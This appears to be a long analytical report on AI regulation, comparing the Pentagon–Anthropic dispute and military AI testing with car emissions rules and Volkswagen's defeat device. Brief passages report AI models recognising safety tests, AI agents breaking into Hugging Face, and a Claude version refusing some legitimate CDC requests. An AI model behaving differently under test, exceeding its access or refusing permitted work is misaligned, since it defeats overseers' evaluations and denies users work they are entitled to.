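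Thezvi quotes Amodei's view that companies that obey a new safety law should still be open to lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei answers the arms-race argument by saying he thinks tighter controls on chips and technology theft would preserve enough of the American lead to leave room for caution. He still rejects a complete pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", WPXI reports. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, said that laws were better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

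Amodei is asking for a public body that can overrule a developer about risk, which the safety frameworks and state laws don't provide. But he has published principles, not a bill, and they don't specify what risk is unacceptable or who would set the thresholds. Anthropic publicly asked for broad powers in June, but its draft bill in October offered much narrower ones. Critics will have a strong case that this is safety washing if its next draft also offers much less than it has asked for in public. If that draft contains the November powers, the October one will look more like a poor opening offer.

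### Whether strict rules protect the leading companies

Other critics make the opposite charge, that the leading companies want strict rules to shut out cheaper rivals. The companies have a clear commercial motive. Axios reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one general comparison and cost 40% less. Customers can also run an open model on their own computers without paying its developer a subscription. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for American companies to call for a slowdown just as such models were undercutting them, though she also believed their safety concerns were real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". China's state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of wanting a regulatory monopoly.

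Safety rules can favour large companies. A $10 million audit is a trivial expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would be ruinous for one with $20 million. Some rules would be even harder on developers of open models, who cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

The details of Anthropic's proposals only partly fit the charge. Its June framework would cover a developer only if it trained a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, two prominent Chinese open models from late 2025, each took less than half that much computing to train. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to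 CAISI (2026). Newer models may exceed the computing limit, but the rules would still exempt most small developers and cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The industry's record before 2026 doesn't fit the charge well either, since large companies spent much of that time trying to weaken safety laws.

The charge is stronger against other parts of the companies' agenda. Blocking chip sales and remote access to data centres would hurt Chinese developers directly, and it would help American companies even if no model became dangerous. Restrictions on open models would remove a cheap alternative from the market. There are serious security reasons for both, but the companies asking for them would also profit. Independent evidence therefore matters more for these measures than for a testing rule that would mainly burden the companies proposing it.

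## Military AI and the standards for testing weapons and critical systems

The arms-race argument also extends to the armed forces, which now use general-purpose AI models built for the commercial market. In 2025 Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of using a supposed race with China to get such models into military systems without the testing that weapons normally undergo. The American defence department adopted much the same race argument in January 2026. Weeks later it blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes the company considered unsafe.

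### Safety limits in the Cold War

Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed limits on the risk from nuclear reactors. Starr had helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and he believed President Truman was right to use atomic weapons against Japan. Although he lived through a real arms race and supported his own side, he wanted society to decide how much risk to accept and engineers to stay within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies do the opposite, citing a race to justify putting rapid adoption first and judging for themselves how much danger is tolerable. Their examples include a January 2025 newspaper article that Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote.

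They also think the United States could lose its advantage because of lower standards. An unreliable model in a targeting system leads to bad decisions, and a model built for the public gives an enemy more ways to tamper with the systems around it. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. Lower military standards could also harm power stations and other civilian systems, because military and civilian engineers borrow each other's standards.

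For most of the Cold War, nuclear engineers did not work to strict numerical thresholds. Starr's limits applied to civilian power stations, and he published them in 1981, more than 30 years after the first Soviet atomic test. American regulators settled on numerical goals only in 1986. The American military's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, supports the argument better. It requires engineers to remove hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and it defines how much risk is acceptable.

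### What engineers mean by a safety case

Khlaaf and Myers West call the companies' approach "safety revisionism", meaning that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but replaced its methods.

| Term | Meaning in engineering | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets, until no intolerable risk remains | Making a model follow human intentions, or stopping dangerous abilities from spreading |
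| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting | A way to set targets for safeguards, or a safeguard in itself |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one | Probing a model for harmful answers, then adjusting its safeguards |

The change in the meaning of "safety case" has the most serious consequences. In older industries, society sets a limit and the safety case shows whether a system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead used the safety case to help set the limit, so the people showing that a model was safe enough would also decide how safe it had to be. Regulators in other fields approve systems on the basis of safety cases, and Khlaaf and Myers West fear that a military official who sees the term will assume that the usual safety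 work has been done.

The Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls when choosing targets in Gaza, although these models were known to be weak in Arabic. If an army bought a model because it scored 95% on a general translation test, its commanders still would not know from that score how many innocent people the tool would mark as fighters.

A safety case for a model that interprets intercepted calls would start with a limit, such as one false alarm a year reaching a targeting officer. If the army intercepts 20,000 calls a year and the model turns an innocent remark into a threat in 0.5% of them, it produces 100 false alarms. Linguists who catch 98% of those would let two through, so the case would fail. A further check that caught half of the rest would reduce the expected number to one. Engineers would have to measure these error rates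 on recordings with the same dialects and background noise as the real calls. They would also have to test the linguists, who might grow careless as they came to trust the tool.

A safety case can also reveal a flaw that no benchmark tests for. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. An engineer listing how the estimate could go wrong would probably have found both problems before anyone relied on it.

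### Whether the criticism is fair to capability tests

Developers can reply that they meant capability tests only to show which safeguards a model needs, not to certify weapons. That is a sensible use of a general test, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that adding systematic safety methods to such tests can be constructive. Khlaaf co-wrote a hazard analysis of code-writing models in 2022.

Their criticism applies better to military buyers who treat general tests as sufficient. The main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. It chose a general "capabilities evaluation" approach and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This suggests that the plan for testing was thin, but it does not show that anyone approved a weapon because of a benchmark score.

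*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the Anthropic dispute, describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run their own tests on each new Claude model before operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. These tests are closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West want, although they reject human performance as a yardstick because models fail in different and less predictable ways. A model could make fewer translation errors than a linguist and still be more dangerous if it repeated the same error in every call.

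Other researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed several ways for a developer to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe, such as arguing that it lacks the ability or is under strong controls. A capability test then becomes evidence for one step of a larger argument. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, kept the older rule that a case must consider the setting in which a system is used, even for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this work still lacks concrete risk thresholds. They are right, but they also say that society should set the thresholds, so engineers cannot supply them by writing a better safety case.

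### Failure rates and general-purpose models

Engineers can measure a failure rate for a defined task. The third of the four Safety Integrity Levels allows a device to fail at most once in 1,000 uses. To be 95% confident that a device meets this limit, they need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, because a device that fails at exactly that rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The fourth and strictest level requires about 30,000 such tests.

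These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. A general-purpose model has no single real use to sample from, and an enemy will look for inputs that nobody tested. A failure rate for the model as a whole would therefore mean very little, though one for a translation tool built on it could be useful. This supports the claim that safety depends on context, but it also means that critics can't reasonably demand a single failure rate from a developer that doesn't know how its customers will use the model.

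Khlaaf and Myers West are least convincing on what AI can do. In 2025 they dismissed as speculative many of the abilities that worried developers, and wrote that the networks behind these models could not solve tasks outside their training data. Since then, Astra has found previously unknown flaws in Chrome and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, so loss of control over AI agents has now happened, at least on a small scale.

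Their conclusion about weapons still holds, because ability does not guarantee reliability. A model that finds a flaw no person had noticed may still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. Greater ability could even make the problem worse if officers trust an impressive model with decisions nobody has tested it on.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress requires the Pentagon to have an Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons. Operational tests show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, which meeting its technical specifications does not guarantee. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It had 94 people before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

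In his memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth said that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He ended the office's contractor support within a week, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that the test office's budget would fall by 80%. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous".

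The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. The office had also shortened the list of programmes it oversees.

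The cuts weakened the oversight of testing just before the Pentagon began to adopt AI much faster. But they affected weapons of every kind, and Hegseth's order mentioned neither AI nor China, so the cuts are not evidence that AI companies persuaded the Pentagon to lower its standards.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth made the link to AI explicit on 9 January 2026, when he issued an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

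Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, alongside hiring and contracting rules. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly to waive requirements, and he wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy requires the department to measure how quickly it adopts AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but its public text sets no limit on how often a system may fail.

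The case for moving faster is reasonable, because commercial models improve within months and a soldier with an outdated tool may be in more danger than one with a new, imperfect one. Hegseth also called for continuous field experiments with feedback in days, which may reveal problems that a laboratory would miss, though some would appear only once people were relying on the system. The 30-day target is very tight for a critical use because each new model needs new tests. Completing the 30,000 tests for the strictest integrity level in that time would mean running 1,000 a day. An army could not hold that many exercises with live drones, although a computer could run that many translations.

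The board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, and the test office must still oversee operational testing of all major acquisition programmes, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains. A programme counts as major if it exceeds certain cost limits or if the office or the defence secretary designates it as major. An AI contract worth $200 million would probably be too small to qualify automatically. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of classified programmes and of those on a faster purchasing route.

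The department's internal rules have less protection than statutes. The board could in principle waive parts of MIL-STD-882, a military standard, and of the department's main directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for rigorous and realistic testing and was last revised in 2023.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over this demand.

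American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

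Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also thought AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

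### Two courts, two results

Hegseth applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the first designation and blocked the wider bans, concluding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Officials had suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

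On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

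The majority's concern has some basis. Anthropic cannot change an installed model, but it can train restrictions into the next one before delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Still, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and the government did not explain in the record of the California case why those tests would miss such a restriction.

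Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That is a strange reason to object to Anthropic's limits, because a model whose behavior nobody can predict is not ready to decide whom to kill. Replacing Claude with a rival's model would not solve this problem.

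The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it for department work, but it does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

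### What the limits cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it could have avoided the designation by dropping two clauses. This is some of the best evidence that an AI company will keep a limit even when that is expensive. However, the limits were not risk thresholds, and Anthropic had no technical means to see the Pentagon's prompts or block a prohibited use, so the clauses worked only if the Pentagon kept to the contract.

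OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. In an internal message later published by The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", which is close to an accusation of safety washing. He was criticising a rival that had just won the business. Neither court examined how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Hegseth replied to Anthropic that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the future of the armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West would agree that technologists should not decide how much risk to life is acceptable, but they wanted legislatures, courts and civil society to decide it in public. The "any lawful use" clause mostly leaves that decision to the Pentagon wherever the law does not address it.

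## Car makers and the limits on exhaust emissions

Car makers have argued against limits on exhaust emissions for more than half a century, often using arguments that AI companies and their trade groups now use. They have said that the technology wasn't ready, that compliance would lead to job losses and that foreign rivals would benefit. The car industry's claims are easier to judge, because engineers could later measure exhaust emissions.

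### What car makers called impossible in the 1970s

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was due a year later. Congress knew that existing cars could not meet the limits. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal quotes legislators who called the limits "drastic medicine" meant to "force the state of the art".

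Legislators had some reason to distrust the industry's estimates. In March 1964 car makers told California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state approved four devices, three of them made by independent suppliers, and in August the car makers said they could install controls for the 1966 model year. This account comes from *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US transport department. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

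The 1970 law let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits by a year if the technology was unavailable despite good-faith efforts. Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester followed. The EPA refused, though the evidence for its decision was thin. Manufacturers and suppliers had run about 500 test cars, and only one had met the limits for both carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. None had been driven the 50,000 miles the law required. The agency had adjusted the companies' results for factors such as lead in the fuel and the ageing of parts, then predicted that the cars would pass.

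In February 1973 a federal appeals court told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to delay the limits. Judge Leventhal wrote that 28% of American workers outside farming earned their living from the car industry and its products. The court thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one.

Test results had improved by the second round of hearings. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three still met the standards. The manufacturers nevertheless said that catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into harmless gases, were not ready, and predicted production stoppages if every car needed one in 1975. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, wrote in his ruling, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), that he might have discounted these warnings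 if they had come only from car makers. But two suppliers of catalyst parts said much the same, even though a delay would hurt their sales.

Ruckelshaus thought models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass, but doubted the rest would. In April 1973 he granted the one-year delay. He also set interim limits for California strict enough to require catalysts, so manufacturers had to learn to build them for about a tenth of the market first.

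That compromise was sensible, but Congress postponed the limits again in 1974. The EPA did the same in 1975 over fears, which turned out to be unfounded, that catalysts would give off dangerous sulphates. The White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975) records that President Ford then asked Congress to keep the existing, looser standards until 1981. Congress settled the dates in 1977.

The table compares the limits with the results of California's tests on four Volvos in June 1976. The results allow for wear over 50,000 miles. The final dates come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. All amounts are in grams per mile.

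| Pollutant | Car without controls | Limit under the 1970 law | Original model year | What happened to the limit | Volvo in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | Delayed to 1980 | 0.20 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | Delayed to 1981 | 2.8 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | Relaxed to 1.0 from 1981 | 0.17 |

Volvo was the first company to ask for a delay, and within four years it had met all three original limits. Its cars used a three-way catalyst, which removes all three pollutants at once but works well only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. A sensor measured the oxygen in the exhaust, and a computer adjusted the fuel to maintain that ratio. Early in 1975 a General Motors vice president called the device "a theoretical possibility". By 1978 the company planned to fit one to every car it built for the 1981 model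 year.

The American manufacturers' objections had some basis. The Volvo had a four-cylinder engine, and nobody had yet made the system work on the larger engines common in American cars. The car's oxygen sensor also needed replacing every 15,000 miles. The industry would have been right to say that it could not fit such a system to every model by 1976, but that is a much narrower claim than that the limits were impossible to meet.

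Drivers and city residents breathed the extra pollution for years. The limit on nitrogen oxides did not return to about 0.4 grams until 1994, 18 years after the original deadline, when a further 60% cut took effect. But the law eventually produced far cleaner cars. Lee and colleagues report that rules phased in from 2004 required cuts of 98% in hydrocarbons and 95% in carbon monoxide compared with uncontrolled cars of 1965.

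Dexter gives much of the credit to foreign competition. Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of rising wages in Sweden and a strong currency, and they hoped better technology would win customers back. He thinks that without them, perhaps nobody would have shown that the three-way catalyst was practical, and Congress might have weakened the limits further. Rivalry with foreign companies therefore supported a strict rule, whereas the arms-race argument treats it as a reason for a loose one. The difference is that the American limits applied to every car sold in the country, so foreign manufacturers had no regulatory advantage there.

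### How Europe's laboratory test lost touch with the road

A legal limit also needs a test that resembles real driving. For decades European officials measured emissions on the New European Driving Cycle, which consisted of about 11 kilometres of gentle driving on rollers in a laboratory. Regulators last amended it in the 1990s. Manufacturers could legally prepare the car to lower the measured emissions, such as by leaving out heavy optional equipment and starting with a fully charged battery.

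In *From Laboratory to Road*, a study for the research organisation ICCT (International Council on Clean Transportation), Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) compared official fuel-use figures with records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. In 2001 new cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and by 2017 the gap was 39%. Since almost all the carbon in fuel becomes carbon dioxide, the 2017 cars also burned about 39% more fuel than advertised, which cost a typical driver about €400 a year.

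Official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 grams per kilometre to 119. Adding the gap between official and on-road emissions to each figure gives roughly 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a cut of only 10%, so about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

Some of the drivers were volunteers who tracked their fuel use online and may not have been typical. But Tietge and colleagues found the same upward trend in company fleets and magazine tests, and expected any bias to stay constant over time. They report that official emissions began to fall faster after the EU introduced binding carbon dioxide standards in 2009, and an earlier edition of their study linked sharp increases in the gap to model redesigns. This suggests that manufacturers learned to design for the test. They did not cause all of the gap, since traffic, weather and driving style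 also affect fuel use. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* estimated that the test's permitted margins contributed between 10% and 20%, in a total gap of about 40%.

In 2017 the EU began to replace the test with one that is more realistic but still understates emissions. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official figures, and diesel cars 18.1% more. New cars must now carry a meter that records the fuel they actually use, according to the European Commission. Anyone checking the official figures therefore no longer has to rely on drivers who volunteer their records.

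### How researchers caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the emissions test, which is different from exploiting a weak test. Researchers exposed the problem on a small budget. The ICCT paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. A presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) puts the award at about $69,000.

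*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed in a government laboratory, at around half the limit or less. The road tests started with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones, so the cars should have done better on the road than in the laboratory. The third car mostly stayed within the limit except on hills, which showed that a diesel could do much better than the other two in ordinary traffic.

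Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and they warned against drawing wider conclusions from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens.

For 16 months, Volkswagen answered regulators' questions with technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted to the software in September 2015, only after the EPA and California's air regulator had threatened to keep its 2016 diesel models off the market by withholding approval until they received a proper explanation.

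In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the engine software to see how it detected a test. When the engine started, the software checked whether the temperatures and air pressure were within a range that included laboratory conditions. If they were, it treated the car as possibly under test and kept the pollution controls on.

The software then checked for signs that the car was on an ordinary road. The official tests follow a published pattern of speeds, so the distance a car should have covered at each moment is known in advance. The American city test covers 17.8 kilometres in about 31 minutes, so a car that has gone 60 kilometres in that time is not being tested. Later versions of the software stored up to seven such patterns, each with an upper and lower bound. Once the car was outside the bounds of every pattern, the software switched to a dirtier mode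 that reduced wear on the exhaust filter. Wrongly treating a car as under test did Volkswagen no harm, because the car just ran clean for longer.

Contag and colleagues examined 926 copies of engine software and found possible test-detecting code in 406. They also describe an older, cruder case in which General Motors sold Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 that ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. At the time, officials tested cars with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

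According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of the diesel cars in the United States, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims.

Volkswagen's rivals also sold diesels that exceeded the emissions limit on the road. After the scandal, British, German and French officials road-tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. A car could therefore pass the European test without being clean, whether or not its maker broke the law. The results do not show that other companies had software like Volkswagen's.

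### The multiplier of 2.1

European officials had been working on a road test before the scandal. Much of the data in ICCT (2014) on the road emissions of 15 diesel cars came from members of the group drafting the rules. The new test required a portable analyser, and in October 2015 national governments had to decide how far its readings could exceed the legal limit.

The limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The governments' representatives agreed to let cars emit 2.1 times that limit on the road, or 168 milligrams. This applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. The allowance would then fall to 1.5 times the limit, or 120 milligrams, for new models in 2020 and all new cars in 2021.

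The industry's European association, ACEA, had lobbied for a generous allowance and more time. The Commission had proposed a lower multiplier, but the governments, several of them with large car industries to protect, raised it. ACEA then warned that even the agreed figures would force manufacturers to withdraw some diesel models early. In February 2016 the European Parliament rejected a veto by 323 votes to 317. The veto needed 376 votes, a majority of all members, to pass.

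There was a technical case for some allowance. Vibration and changing temperatures make a portable analyser less accurate than laboratory equipment. If it can read 50% too high, a car that emits exactly 80 milligrams may appear to emit 120, and a regulator who enforced 80 strictly would fail a car that complied. The analyser can also read too low, so a car that exceeds the limit may appear to meet it.

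Measurement error was also the official reason for only part of the allowance. Of the 88 milligrams that the 2.1 multiplier added to the limit, 40 were a margin for error and 48 gave manufacturers time to adapt. The Commission later cut the margin from 50% to 43%, and in 2023 to 10%, which brought the road limit down to 88 milligrams. Better instruments explain some of that reduction, but it also suggests that the original margin was generous.

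Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the multiplier in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour, finding that the Commission had used a technical regulation to change a limit that only the Parliament and the national governments together could change. The court left the multiplier in place for a time so that the Parliament and governments could pass a law. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the cities' case because the regulation did not directly affect their power to restrict traffic. It did not decide whether the Commission had acted lawfully. By then the 2.1 multiplier had already expired for new cars.

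Although the multiplier weakened the law on paper, it made it stricter in practice, because most diesel cars had been emitting far more than 2.1 times the limit and no road test before then had prevented this. Officials published the figure, so it was not a secret concession. Still, a buyer who read that a new diesel met a limit of 80 milligrams would not have guessed that it could lawfully emit 168.

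### Euro 7 and the American repeal

Similar arguments have shaped the newest rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed Euro 7, which would have lowered the limit on nitrogen oxides for diesel cars from 80 to 60 milligrams, the level that already applied to petrol cars. Car makers and eight governments, including those of France and Italy, objected that it would divert money from developing electric cars. Some also pointed to competition from China and the United States. The final version, adopted in 2024, kept the existing exhaust limits for cars but added limits on particles from brakes and minimum standards for how long batteries last. New models must comply from 29 November 2026.

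The objection was partly reasonable, since electric cars produce no exhaust and engineering money spent on cutting exhaust emissions can't also be spent on developing them. But the stricter limit would have covered diesel cars that will remain on the road for many years, and petrol cars were already meeting it.

Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, have reopened the gap between test and road emissions. Their official figures depend on how often officials assume drivers charge them. Those registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the road but only 24 in the tests, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. T&E is a campaign group, but its figures come from the EU's environment agency. T&E says that ACEA wants to cancel a correction planned for 2027, and New Energy World reports that an early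 draft in the European Parliament would freeze further corrections. The gap can now be measured using fuel meters in the cars themselves, and ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) draws on readings from about 8 million cars.

The United States went further in February 2026, when the EPA repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. It also withdrew the basis for those standards, its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It kept the limits on nitrogen oxides and other pollutants that harm people directly. The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate greenhouse gases from cars and that the standards had made cars more expensive; foreign competition was not its main argument.

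The EPA also argued that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the world's climate. This argument resembles the reasoning behind an AI company's competitor clause and has the same weakness, since any country could say the same of its own cars.

### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The comparison with exhaust limits is not established, and writers on AI risk more often look to aviation, nuclear power and finance. Contag and colleagues came close to making it in their work on car emissions, when they warned that regulators would find it increasingly hard to check complex software, such as that of self-driving cars, from outside.

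The comparison is most useful for judging claims that a rule is impossible to meet. The car makers of 1973 knew their engines better than the EPA did, and some of their warnings about production were sound. But they underestimated what the industry could achieve, partly because they had little reason to look hard for a solution until a law required one. AI companies may likewise be right that a particular safeguard is not ready and still underestimate how quickly they could build it. The comparison gives weaker support for demanding a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, because engineers in 1970 already knew how to measure exhaust emissions and only needed to reduce them.

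Congress could set a legal limit of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and the companies then argued about when they had to meet it. Even the dispute over the 2.1 multiplier concerned a known error in a device, and engineers later reduced that error. No AI law states what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and no instrument can measure that probability. An AI developer and its critics may differ about a model's risk by a factor of 100, with no measurement that could settle the disagreement.

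Volkswagen's software could tell tests from real use because people had written and adjusted it to do so. Some AI models can also tell the difference, but they may pick this up in training without anyone intending it. No evidence has emerged that an AI company has programmed a model to recognise a safety test and behave better during it, and a company that misjudges its model's behaviour has not committed fraud.

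Outsiders can also investigate a car more easily than an AI model. Contag and colleagues could find the stored test patterns because engineers had written them as separate, labelled pieces of code. A language model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The West Virginia team could also test a Volkswagen without asking the company, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model.

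## Firms allowed to assess themselves in aviation and banking

Car makers had to pass an official test, however weak, but aircraft makers and large banks do much of the assessment themselves, under rules that a public authority sets. Boeing employees approve much of the work on Boeing's designs on the American government's behalf, and investigators have traced in detail how this arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. Many banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, which determines how much capital they need, and economists have measured how far German banks understated their risks when they did this.

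### Why regulators delegate

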